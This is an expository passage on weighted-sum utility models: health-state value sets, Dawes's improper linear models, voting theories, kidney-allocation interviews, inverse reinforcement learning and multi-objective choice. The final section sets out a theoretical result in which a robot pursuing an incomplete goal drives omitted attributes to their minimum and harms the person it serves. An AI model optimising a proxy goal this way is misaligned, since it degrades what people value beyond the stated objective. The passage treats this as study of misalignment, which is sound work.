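The formula can fail when options come with different amounts of information. If the features record which adjectives describe a stranger, adding a mildly good one raises one stranger's rating and lowers another's, so preferential independence fails and no additive function fits. The weights might still be constant if the features are instead what the reader believes about the stranger. Someone who reads only that a stranger is very kind may assume that the rest of the stranger's character is just as good, and a mildly good adjective then replaces that guess with a less flattering fact.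 But an analyst can't see those beliefs and has to work with the words on the page. The same effect may make residents like an excellent plan less when a council adds a list of minor benefits to the leaflet.

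## Surveys and fitted weights in health, expert judgement and voting

### Scoring a state of health

England's health service decides which new treatments to pay for partly by putting weights on a state vector. The vector comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients pick one of five levels on each dimension, from no problems (level 1) to extreme problems (level 5). Their answers form a five-digit code, so someone with slight problems walking, moderate problems with usual activities, severe pain and no other problems is in state 21341.

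A *value set* converts the code into a single number. On the scale described in ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a notice from a society of health economists, full health (11111) scores 1, death scores 0, and each level below the best on any dimension subtracts a fixed amount. These are the amounts in the set that Nancy Devlin and colleagues published for England in 2018.

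| Dimension | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

State 21341 loses 0.058 + 0.063 + 0.276 = 0.397, so it scores 0.603. The worst state, 55555, loses 1.285 and scores −0.285, meaning the average respondent thinks it is worse than being dead.

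This utility is additive but not linear in the levels. Going from slight to moderate pain lowers utility by 0.021, and going from moderate to severe pain lowers it by 0.192. The utility becomes linear if we replace the five levels with twenty yes-or-no features, one for each cell of the table.

The amounts come from interviews with the public. In a *time trade-off*, a respondent imagines living in some state for ten years and then dying, and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is six, the state is worth 0.6. For states that seem worse than death, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in that state. If the respondent says the twenty years are only as good as seven healthy ones, they would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state is worth −0.3.

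Health economists then multiply the score by time to get *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Four years in state 21341 count as about 2.4 QALYs. Only the health score is a weighted sum. An extra year is worth more to someone in better health, so health and length of life are complements, as housing and parks are for Cara.

There are 3,125 possible states, too many to ask about. For the newest British set, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of them. The scores of the other 3,000 or so come from a statistical model fitted to those answers, so they depend on the model's assumption about how problems combine. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, note that recent critics have asked whether anyone has justified or tested this step properly.

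### Do health problems add up?

The value set that British officials relied on for more than twenty years made two deductions on top of a plain sum of the usual amounts. It was based on interviews from 1993 and an older version of the questionnaire with three levels (none, some and extreme). The first deduction was 0.081 for having any problem at all. Analysts call the second the N3 term. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, describe it as a further 0.269 off any state with an extreme problem on at least one dimension, which covers 211 of the 243 states.

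A patient's first extreme problem lowers utility much more than the second, which violates preferential independence. An example is the comparison between a person who can't do their usual activities but walks normally and one who has some problems with both.

| | No pain | Extreme pain |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme problems with usual activities, none with mobility | 0.556 | 0.170 |
| Some problems with both | 0.814 | 0.159 |

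Without pain, the second person is much better off. If both are in extreme pain, each has already lost the 0.269, and the first person comes out slightly ahead. No additive function can produce this reversal. The reversal is small, though, and the N3 term may partly reflect the jump from "some" to "extreme", with no levels between them. The five-level sets have no such term.

The Health Utilities Index, another questionnaire, uses Keeney's multiplicative form. Its third version covers eight attributes (vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain) with five or six levels each. David Feeny and colleagues published its formula in 2002. Each level has a multiplier, which is 1 if there is no problem, and the score is

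1.371 × (the product of the eight multipliers) − 0.371.

The multipliers for blindness and deafness are both 0.61. A person with either condition and no other problem scores 1.371 × 0.61 − 0.371 = 0.465, a loss of 0.535. A person with both conditions scores 0.139. If the two losses were added, the score would be −0.07.

The losses from having each of the eight attributes at its worst while the rest are perfect add up to about 4.8, but the loss from having all eight at their worst is only 1.36. Feeny and colleagues checked the formula against scores from a separate survey, and it predicted them well. Some of the gap may come from the questions, since a respondent who has to imagine perfect health apart from one terrible problem is likely to dwell on that problem. But the exaggeration would have to be very large to explain a factor of more than three.

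Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, as it did for housing × parks, so an additive formula can still rank the health states. The multiplicative form matters because health services also use the size of the differences in value between states. Restoring a person's hearing is worth 0.535 QALYs a year if they can see and 0.326 if they are blind, so a service that paid a fixed price per QALY would pay 39 per cent less to treat the blind person. Under an additive value set, it would pay the same for both.

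### The weights now in official use

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. Independent reviewers raised concerns about the interviews and modelling behind the 2018 England set, so NICE never adopted it and instead had analysts convert five-level answers back to the old three-level scale. According to Cheng and colleagues, NICE switched to Rowen and colleagues' UK set for all its standard analyses of adult health on 27 August 2026.

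Usual activities and anxiety or depression carry more relative weight in the new set than in the old one. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that mobility and self-care carry less, and that pain is still the biggest concern. The worst state scores −0.567, close to the old −0.594, but most intermediate states score higher than before. The average over all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322.

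Suppose this raises the value of a poor state of health from 0.4 to 0.5 and that of a good one from 0.8 to 0.82. A cancer drug that gives a patient two more years in the poor state now produces 1 QALY instead of 0.8. A skin treatment that moves a patient from the poor state to the good one for two years now produces 0.64 QALYs instead of 0.8.

Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. The QALYs gained rose by an average of 12.5 per cent for cancer treatments. For non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it, they fell by 37.5 per cent, and the cost of each QALY rose by 61 per cent. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) lists migraine, sleep apnoea and psoriasis among the conditions in that group. The drugs' effects did not change, so these shifts come entirely from how the questionnaire and its value set turn health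 into a number.

Two different sets of weights can still give almost the same average score for a whole population. Cheng and colleagues scored the answers of 7,169 adults in England with both five-level sets. The average was 0.891 under the new UK set and 0.885 under the 2018 England set, even though the UK set's lowest score is almost twice as far below zero. Nearly half of the adults reported no problems, so they scored 1 under both sets. The gap was wider among those who called their health very bad, who averaged 0.243 under the UK set and 0.313 under the England set.

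### Experts against rough weights

Psychologists found that the exact weights can matter very little. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a list of scores. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the results for five data sets. Each figure is the correlation between the predictions and the true outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

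| Outcome to predict | Experts or judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights, new cases | Best weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
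| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first row, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which neurotic, using eleven scores from a personality test. In the next two, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by their peers. The fourth row is about an admissions committee at the University of Oregon, whose ratings of applicants Dawes compared with what the faculty thought of the students later. (Only 23 students had comparable committee ratings, so 0.19 is a rough figure.)

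For the second column, the researchers found the weights that best reproduced the judges' own predictions, then used a formula with those weights in place of the judges. The formula did better than the judges in every row, even though its weights came only from their predictions. The usual explanation is that judges have a sensible policy but apply it unevenly because they get tired or distracted, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

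But the judges' policy seems to have contributed little. Dawes and Corrigan rescaled the scores to have the same spread, gave each weight the right sign, and picked its size at random. Ten thousand such formulas did about as well on average as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than either. In three of the four rows that report results for new cases, equal weights also beat weights fitted to real outcomes, because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says fitting is worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 cases per feature.

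The judges did know what to look for, which no formula could supply. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded did.

### A good fit to something that isn't a sum

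The ellipses are the most telling case for anyone who wants to infer a person's values from a good fit. The experimenters assigned each ellipse a value based on its size (i), its eccentricity (j) and how grey it was (k), using the formula

ij + jk + ik.

Every term is a product, so the value of each feature depends on the other two. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the result.

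Cara's example shows why. With tax fixed, her utility is housing × parks. Across the 25 plans in which housing and parks each run from 1 to 5, the closest weighted sum is 3 × housing + 3 × parks − 9, and its correlation with her true utility is 0.95. The correlation is high because more of either feature is always better for her, so the sum and her true utility rise together over most of the range. An analyst who saw only the correlation might well conclude that Cara's utility is a weighted sum. But the sum gives 9 to both (3, 3) and (5, 1), while Cara values them at 9 and 5.

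In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called weighted-sum models of judgement *paramorphic*, meaning that they can simulate people's judgements even if people do nothing like a weighted sum in their heads. To find out whether someone is using a weighted sum, we have to look at the cases where a weighted sum and other rules predict different judgements, and these may be a small part of the data.

### When features conflict

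Dawes attributes the success of rough weights to what decision analysts call a *flat maximum*, meaning that moving away from the best weights hardly changes the scores. He adds that the features should not be negatively correlated. Suppose two features have the same spread, and one score gives double weight to the first feature while another gives double weight to the second. How closely the two scores agree depends on the correlation between the features.

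| Correlation between the features | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 |

Students with high test scores tend to have high grades too, so any positive weights on the two pick out much the same students. In plans for a town, more of one feature often means less of another. Suppose the council has six units of land to divide between housing and parks. One resident puts a weight of 2 on housing and 3 on parks, and another puts 3 on housing and 2 on parks.

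| Housing | Parks | Weights (2, 3) | Weights (3, 2) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 17 | 6 |

The two residents rank the plans in opposite orders, and equal weights give the plans the same score. Such conflict is normal near the end of a decision, because once the council has rejected every plan that another plan beats on both features, any remaining plan with more housing than another must have fewer parks.

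Dawes's favourite example has this problem. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping people from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which features mattered, and the answers were stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each feature. Nobody could agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that beat the existing one on all three features, and the city council accepted it.

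Separating the facts from the weights was clearly a good idea, and it produced a bullet that both sides could accept. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight bullets were left after removing those that another bullet matched or beat on every feature. Any positive weights would have led to one of the eight, and which one depended on the weights, so equal weights were as much a policy choice as any others. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated. Equal weights on three features therefore gave about two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single feature, much as splitting parks into playgrounds and woodland would favour parks.

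### Voting by dot product

Political scientists have debated for decades whether voters evaluate candidates with a dot product. The traditional view, *proximity theory*, is that people vote for the candidate whose positions are closest to their own. Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, proposed that most people have only a vague preference for one direction of policy, which they hold more or less intensely. Suppose each issue has a scale from −5 to 5, with 0 as neutral. The sign of a person's position is the side they take, and its size is how strongly they favor it. A voter with positions v values a candidate with positions c at v·c, so the voter's positions are the weights and the candidate's are the features.

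Suppose Ines is at 2 on building homes and 1 on creating parks. One candidate, Moss, agrees with her exactly, at (2, 1). Another, Reed, is on the same side of both issues but feels much more strongly, at (4, 3). Under the directional theory, Moss is worth 4 + 1 = 5 to Ines and Reed is worth 8 + 3 = 11, so she votes for Reed. Under proximity theory, she votes for Moss because Moss's position is closest to hers.

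The two formulas are closer than they look. If proximity voters judge candidates by squared distance, their utility is

−|v − c|² = 2(v·c) − |v|² − |c|²,

where |c|² is the sum of the squares of the candidate's positions. The term |v|² is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect Ines's choice. The theories therefore differ only over |c|², which is a penalty for extreme candidates. It is 5 for Moss and 25 for Reed. With |c|² as an extra feature, proximity voting is itself a case of linear utility.

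Without a penalty, a voter would always want a candidate on her own side to be more extreme, just as Ana always wants another hectare of park. Rabinowitz and Macdonald avoid this by assuming that voters reject candidates outside a "region of acceptability". This makes the theory more believable, but it abandons the pure dot product for very extreme candidates, where the dot product goes wrong.

### Testing the two theories

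To test the two formulas, researchers survey voters, asking them to place themselves and the candidates on each scale and to rate how much they like each candidate. The researchers then check which formula fits the ratings better. Dozens of articles have done this, and their results conflict.

Jeffrey Lewis and Gary King argued at the end of the 1990s that the data couldn't settle the question, because the answer depended on statistical assumptions that nobody could test. The algebra above shows one reason. If researchers use the average placement of each candidate, Reed's penalty of 25 is the same for every voter, so it looks the same as unpopularity with another cause, such as a dull voice. Researchers who allow for general popularity therefore can't detect the penalty, while those who don't may mistake the effect of the voice for it.

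Another problem is that using each voter's own placement of the candidates favours proximity theory, because people tend to assume that politicians they like agree with them. Rabinowitz and his co-authors prefer average placements, but *The proximity and the directional theories of issue voting*, a comparison of American and German data, reports that their measure tends to bias the results towards the directional theory.

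A third possible explanation for a vote for Reed is that Ines wants policy to end up exactly at (2, 1) but expects any politician to achieve only half of what they promise. She would then expect Moss to deliver (1, 0.5) and Reed to deliver (2, 1.5), which is closer to what she wants. Political scientists call this *discounting*. *Representation in Congressional Campaigns*, a study of US Senate elections, presents evidence for discounting and directional voting as a pair. Treating them together may be good enough for predicting votes, but only a discounting voter has an ideal policy.

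Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling published an experiment in 2008 that separates the three theories. They worked out every arrangement of a voter, two candidates and the existing policy in which the theories predict different votes, then put such choices to a representative sample of Americans, using invented candidates with stated positions on health care. Proximity voting was about twice as common as discounting and four times as common as directional voting. Those ratios imply that roughly six voters in seven had an ideal policy, as Dev does for parks, and one in seven fitted the dot product.

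This is much better evidence than the surveys provide, because the experimenters chose the candidates' positions and nobody had to guess them. A supporter of the directional theory could still object that Rabinowitz and Macdonald's claim was about voters with vague preferences, and that showing people exactly where everyone stands on a numbered scale may encourage them to measure distances. The experiment also used a single issue, so it didn't test whether voters add across issues, as all three theories assume in their usual forms.

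### Asking people who should get a kidney

Researchers can ask people to explain how they choose instead of inferring the rule from their choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant said which facts about patients ought to matter, then thought aloud while choosing between two patients in each of three cases. The patients differed in years of life they would gain, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

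At the end of the interviews, participants saw descriptions of five ways to decide, including going with their gut and following if-then rules. Many said giving each feature a weight and comparing totals was closest to what they had done. When asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but not by how much. Four participants had given the patients something like points. One counted three points in favour of one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life should count for more.

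Half the participants gave answers that were harder to fit, because they used cut-offs or treated some feature in a non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others cared about time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. Keswani and colleagues say that thresholds violate the additivity assumption of linear models, but these two examples violate only linearity, since a function that jumps at a threshold can still be a term in a sum.

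At least seven of the 20 participants ignored some differences between patients as too small to matter, which is a more serious departure from linear utility. One put years of life first and then looked at dependents, "but that's only if the first factor is close." Tversky's students described the same rule, and it can lead to circular choices.

Two participants thought that dependents should count only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. This is an interaction between features, which no additive function of them can represent. Another participant said he gave the waiting list more weight in the third case than in the second because the patients were more alike in other ways. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it sounds, because even with fixed weights, the waiting list decides the choice more often when the patients are otherwise nearly equal, and this might feel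 like caring about it more.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these rules are. Three choices per person are also too few to test whether a weighted sum would have predicted the same people's decisions. It might have done so quite well, since a weighted sum can predict choices even when the judge multiplies features together or has no formula in mind. People also don't always know why they chose as they did. The interviews are most useful for showing where to look for failures of a weighted sum, such as pairs of patients who differ slightly on the most important feature, or a patient with grown-up children.

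Four participants also revised an opinion during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. An analyst who had fitted weights to the first half of his interview would have given working hours a weight of zero. The interviewers had chosen the last two cases because people in an earlier study often gave different answers to them on different days, so the interviews probably make preferences look less settled than they would be over a typical set of patients.

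## Simulated agents that learn or maximise weighted features

### Reading weights from behaviour

Drivers trade speed against safety many times a minute, and few of them could write down the weights they use. But anyone can watch them drive. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to get. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.)

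Researchers usually model the situation as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the world's current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Each state has a reward. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1.

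Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward of a state s is w·φ(s), where φ is the feature map. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …].

Every term contains the same weights, so we can take them outside:

w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π).

Abbeel and Ng call the vector μ(π) the *feature expectations* of the policy π. It lists how much of each feature π is expected to collect in total, with later amounts discounted. The policy's value is the dot product of this vector and the vector of feature weights.

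Suppose a robot has to cross a park, either in two steps over grass or in four along a path, and γ is 0.9. The features are steps on grass and steps on the path. The shortcut has feature expectations of (1 + 0.9, 0), or (1.9, 0), and the path has (0, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about (0, 3.44). With weights of −5 on grass and −1 on path, the shortcut is worth −9.5 and the path −3.44, so the robot takes the path. If we see it do so and assume that both weights are negative, we can conclude that the weight on grass is at least 1.8 times as large in magnitude as the weight on path. Like an answer in the heart transplant questionnaire, the observation rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a boundary through the origin.

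This calculation assumes that rewards add up over time as well as over features. An agent that gets a larger penalty for its tenth step on the grass than for its first doesn't fit this assumption, unless the state also records how many steps it has taken.

### Weights of zero explain everything

If the robot's policy is optimal for its weights, w·μ(π) is at least as high for that policy as for any other. A weight vector of zeros always meets this condition because it makes every policy worth 0. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution useless in practice, since it makes all other behaviour optimal too. Giving every state the same reward has the same effect. So if we assume only that an agent acts optimally, we cannot prove that it wants anything by watching it, however long we watch.

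Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They derived three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and one for an observer who has seen only some of its behaviour. They proposed choosing, from all the rewards that would explain the behaviour, the one that makes that behaviour stand out most from the alternatives. In the version that Komanduru and Honorio restate, the algorithm maximises the gap between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty for large rewards. It also caps the size of the rewards.

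This produces an answer, but Ng and Russell called their criteria heuristics. Suppose the robot's two routes are the only ones and we limit each weight to between −1 and 1. With a small penalty, the widest gap between the routes comes from a weight of −1 on grass and +1 on path, so we would conclude that the robot enjoys walking on the path, when it may only dislike the path less than the grass.

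Komanduru and Honorio represent each alternative action in each state as a point. A reward explains the agent's behaviour if a plane through the origin has all the points on one side. If no such plane exists, only a trivial reward makes the behaviour optimal. In other cases, many planes work. There is also a borderline case in which every suitable plane touches one of the points, which means that the agent's policy ties with another. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can then make the behaviour look impossible to explain, and no finite amount of data is sure to show whether it can be explained.

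Another solution is to drop the assumption that the agent always does what is best. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed a probabilistic approach that in effect extends the Bradley–Terry–Luce model from pairs of options to any number. Choosing among all three plans, Ana would pick plan B about 98 per cent of the time, and someone with zero weights would pick it a third of the time. If a resident chooses B ten times out of ten, that record has a probability of 81 per cent under Ana's weights and about 1 in 59,000 under zero weights, so indifference is no longer a good explanation of purposeful behaviour. But behaviour still gives no information about a feature's weight if every available option has the same amount of that feature.

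### Copying a driver without knowing the driver's weights

Abbeel and Ng avoided much of the difficulty by aiming only for a computer that performed as well as an expert by the expert's own standards, whether or not it discovered those standards.

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, in a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
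3. If the margin is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so under any weights of length 1 or less, including the expert's real ones, the mixture's value is at most ε below that of the expert's policy. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops and that the number of rounds it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward isn't exactly linear, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

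To follow a mixture, the computer picks one of the policies at random at the start and sticks to it. This is fine for a linear agent, but not for every agent. Suppose the only feature is a car's position across the road. A coin toss between the left-hand ditch and the right-hand ditch has the same average position as driving down the middle, so a linear agent values the two equally.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car travelled at 56 miles an hour, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could change lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The table shows the share of time spent in each condition for three of these styles.

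| Style | | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstration | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | Computer | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| | Weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | Demonstration | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| | Computer | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| | Weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Middle lane | Demonstration | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
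| | Computer | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Weight | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The nice driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and the nasty driver hits as many cars as possible. The weights for both make sense. The third driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars, and the weights for this driver are misleading. They imply that the driver dislikes the right lane almost twice as much as the left, although the demonstration included no driving in either, and the weight on collisions is slightly positive. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and reading these as a description of the driver's goals would go beyond the evidence.

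The method needed far less data than the theory requires. With 15 features, the theorem guarantees that about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible reward, 95 per cent of the time. The driving experiment used one demonstration for each driving style. However, there was no true reward to score the driving against, and a person picked the final policy by inspection after 30 rounds.

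In a second test, on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, they set the rewards themselves, so they could measure success. Their method approached the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's moves directly, and it needed even fewer when they specified which features had non-zero weights.

### Learning the weights of a society

These methods estimate one agent's weights on features chosen in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the features as well, and find several sets of weights at once. They start from a list of named values, such as safety and comfort, and assume that people broadly agree on what each value means but disagree about how much it matters. A neural network learns to score every action in every state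 on each value, and these scores are the features. Each group of similar people has its own weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn people's values from comparisons between two courses of action rather than from demonstrations. They think demonstrations are risky because rewards learned from them may separate the best behaviour from everything else without ranking the rest. Each person answers two kinds of question, such as "which of these journeys is safer?" and "which do you prefer overall?" The computer assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the weights and the scores to fit, and repeats. It also learns a policy for each group as it goes, and people answer new questions about the behaviour these policies produce.

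Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran two tests with simulated people. In the first, 15 firefighters with five sets of weights among them balanced professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives no matter what. In the second, 28 people with 14 sets of weights among them wanted a car to reach its destination safely and comfortably. The researchers ran each method ten times and checked it on comparisons not used to train it.

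| Firefighters | Overall preferences reproduced | Largest loss from following the learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, no new questions | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| Competing method, with new questions | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.2 |

The new method found four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two, so it usually merged two of the five real groups. In the car test, it reproduced 90.8 per cent of overall preferences, compared with 89.0 per cent for the competing method, but found only four to six groups. It was worst at learning what comfort meant, with 74.8 per cent agreement.

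The methods in the first two rows of the table predict preferences almost equally well, but an agent acting on the earlier method's weights and features fights fires incompetently. An agent that maximises a score seeks out whatever scores highest, which can lead it into situations that the comparisons did not cover, where the score may be badly wrong. Predicting choices well is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to maximise.

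The experiment can't show that societies have linear values, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave every simulated person linear weights. They list non-linear and context-dependent values as future work. They also built their simulated people from policies that are best under some set of weights, which leaves out anyone who would prefer a compromise that isn't best under any set of weights.

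### Options that no weights select

For example, suppose the council can build 1,000 homes and no park, ten hectares of park and no homes, or 400 homes and four hectares of park. Counting homes in hundreds and parkland in hectares, the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights of p on homes and q on parks, they score 10p, 10q and 4p + 4q. Suppose neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. If p is at least as large as q, the balanced plan scores at most 8p, which is less than 10p. If q is larger, it scores less than 8q, which is less than 10q. So the balanced plan never scores highest, even though neither of the other plans beats it on both features. If both weights are zero, all three plans tie.

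A resident could easily prefer (4, 4). If we inferred weights from that choice, the only non-zero weights that fit would be negative. For example, weights of (−1, −1) give the three plans scores of −10, −10 and −8, so we would conclude that a resident who wanted both homes and parks disliked both.

As with Arrow's believer in equality, the reason is that a blend of options scores only the average of their scores. An *extreme point* is an option that is not a blend of other available options. In any finite list of options, or any closed and bounded set, at least one extreme point has the highest score. An equal blend of the first two plans is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both features, so at least one of those plans must outscore (4, 4) whenever either weight is positive. Conversely, if no blend beats an option on both features, some non-negative weights make that option best or tied for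 best. For instance, (6, 6) would win whenever neither weight was more than one and a half times the other.

The shape of the whole set matters.

- If the set has a dent in its outer edge, as it does with (4, 4), weighted sums skip everything in the dent.
- If the edge is flat, as it was for Alice and Bob's cake, the best plan jumps from one end to the other.
- If the edge bulges outwards, every point on it is extreme. When the squares of the two features can't add up to more than 100, equal weights choose about (7.1, 7.1), and a small change in the weights moves the best plan only slightly.

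Linear utility therefore leads to extreme plans when the possibilities have corners or dents, rather than in every case. One corner can be best for a wide range of weights, which also explains why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sometimes found two groups with different weights but the same best policy.

Multi-objective decision making has several rules that can select a balanced option.

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
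|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Lower of the two features | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Distance from the ideal (10, 10), where less is better | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |

Another rule is to set a minimum for one feature and maximise the other. Requiring at least three hectares of park and then building as many homes as possible also gives (4, 4). Each rule has drawbacks. Ranking options by their lower feature, for instance, puts (4, 4) above (100, 3.9), which few people would accept.

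When chance is involved, these rules can score the average outcome differently from the outcomes themselves, as Cara's utility did. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average outcome of (5, 5). The product at that average is 25, which beats the balanced plan's 16, but the product is 0 however the coin lands. Using averages fills in every dent because lotteries make the blends available, but the town that actually gets built may still lack homes or parks, which doesn't help a resident who wants both.

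Non-linear rules are also harder to use in a Markov decision process. If rewards don't add up, the best next action can depend on what the agent has already collected. For example, an agent that maximises the lower of the two features should switch to parks after years of building homes. An agent with fixed weights can choose based on the current state, without keeping track of past rewards.

### Leaving a feature out

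The choice of features can do as much damage as the choice of rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. They assume that:

- the person always wants more of every attribute on a full list,
- resources are limited, and lowering any attribute frees some for the others,
- the robot's goal mentions only some attributes and always rises with each of those, and
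- the robot pushes its goal as high as it can.

Neither the person's utility nor the robot's goal has to be linear. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal is at the lowest possible level. If one were not, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to increase something that its goal includes.

Suppose a person's utility is √a + √b + √c and the budget allows a + b + c to reach 12. The best split is (4, 4, 4), which gives a utility of 6.

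| Goal | Robot's choice | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| √a + √b + √c | (4, 4, 4) | 6 |
| √a + √b | (6, 6, 0) | 4.9 |
| 2a + b | (12, 0, 0) | 3.5 |

If the world starts at (1, 1, 4), where utility is 4, a robot with the second goal might use the spare budget first and reach (4, 4, 4), which would delight the person. The robot would then take resources from c, and utility would fall to 4.9. With the third goal, the person ends up worse off than at the start.

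Adding c to the linear goal doesn't help, because a robot maximising 2a + b + c still chooses (12, 0, 0). Omitting c from the curved goal lowers the person's utility by 1.1, while replacing the curves with these unequal weights lowers it by 2.5 even if no feature is missing. So the goal needs to reflect how quickly the person's interest in each feature diminishes as they get more of it, as well as include every feature.

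Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases. It gives two conditions under which an incomplete goal is certain to push the person's utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The square roots above don't meet the second condition, since c can't go below zero and so the person can't lose more than √c. If we use logarithms instead, the utility of (6, 6, c) falls without limit as c approaches zero.

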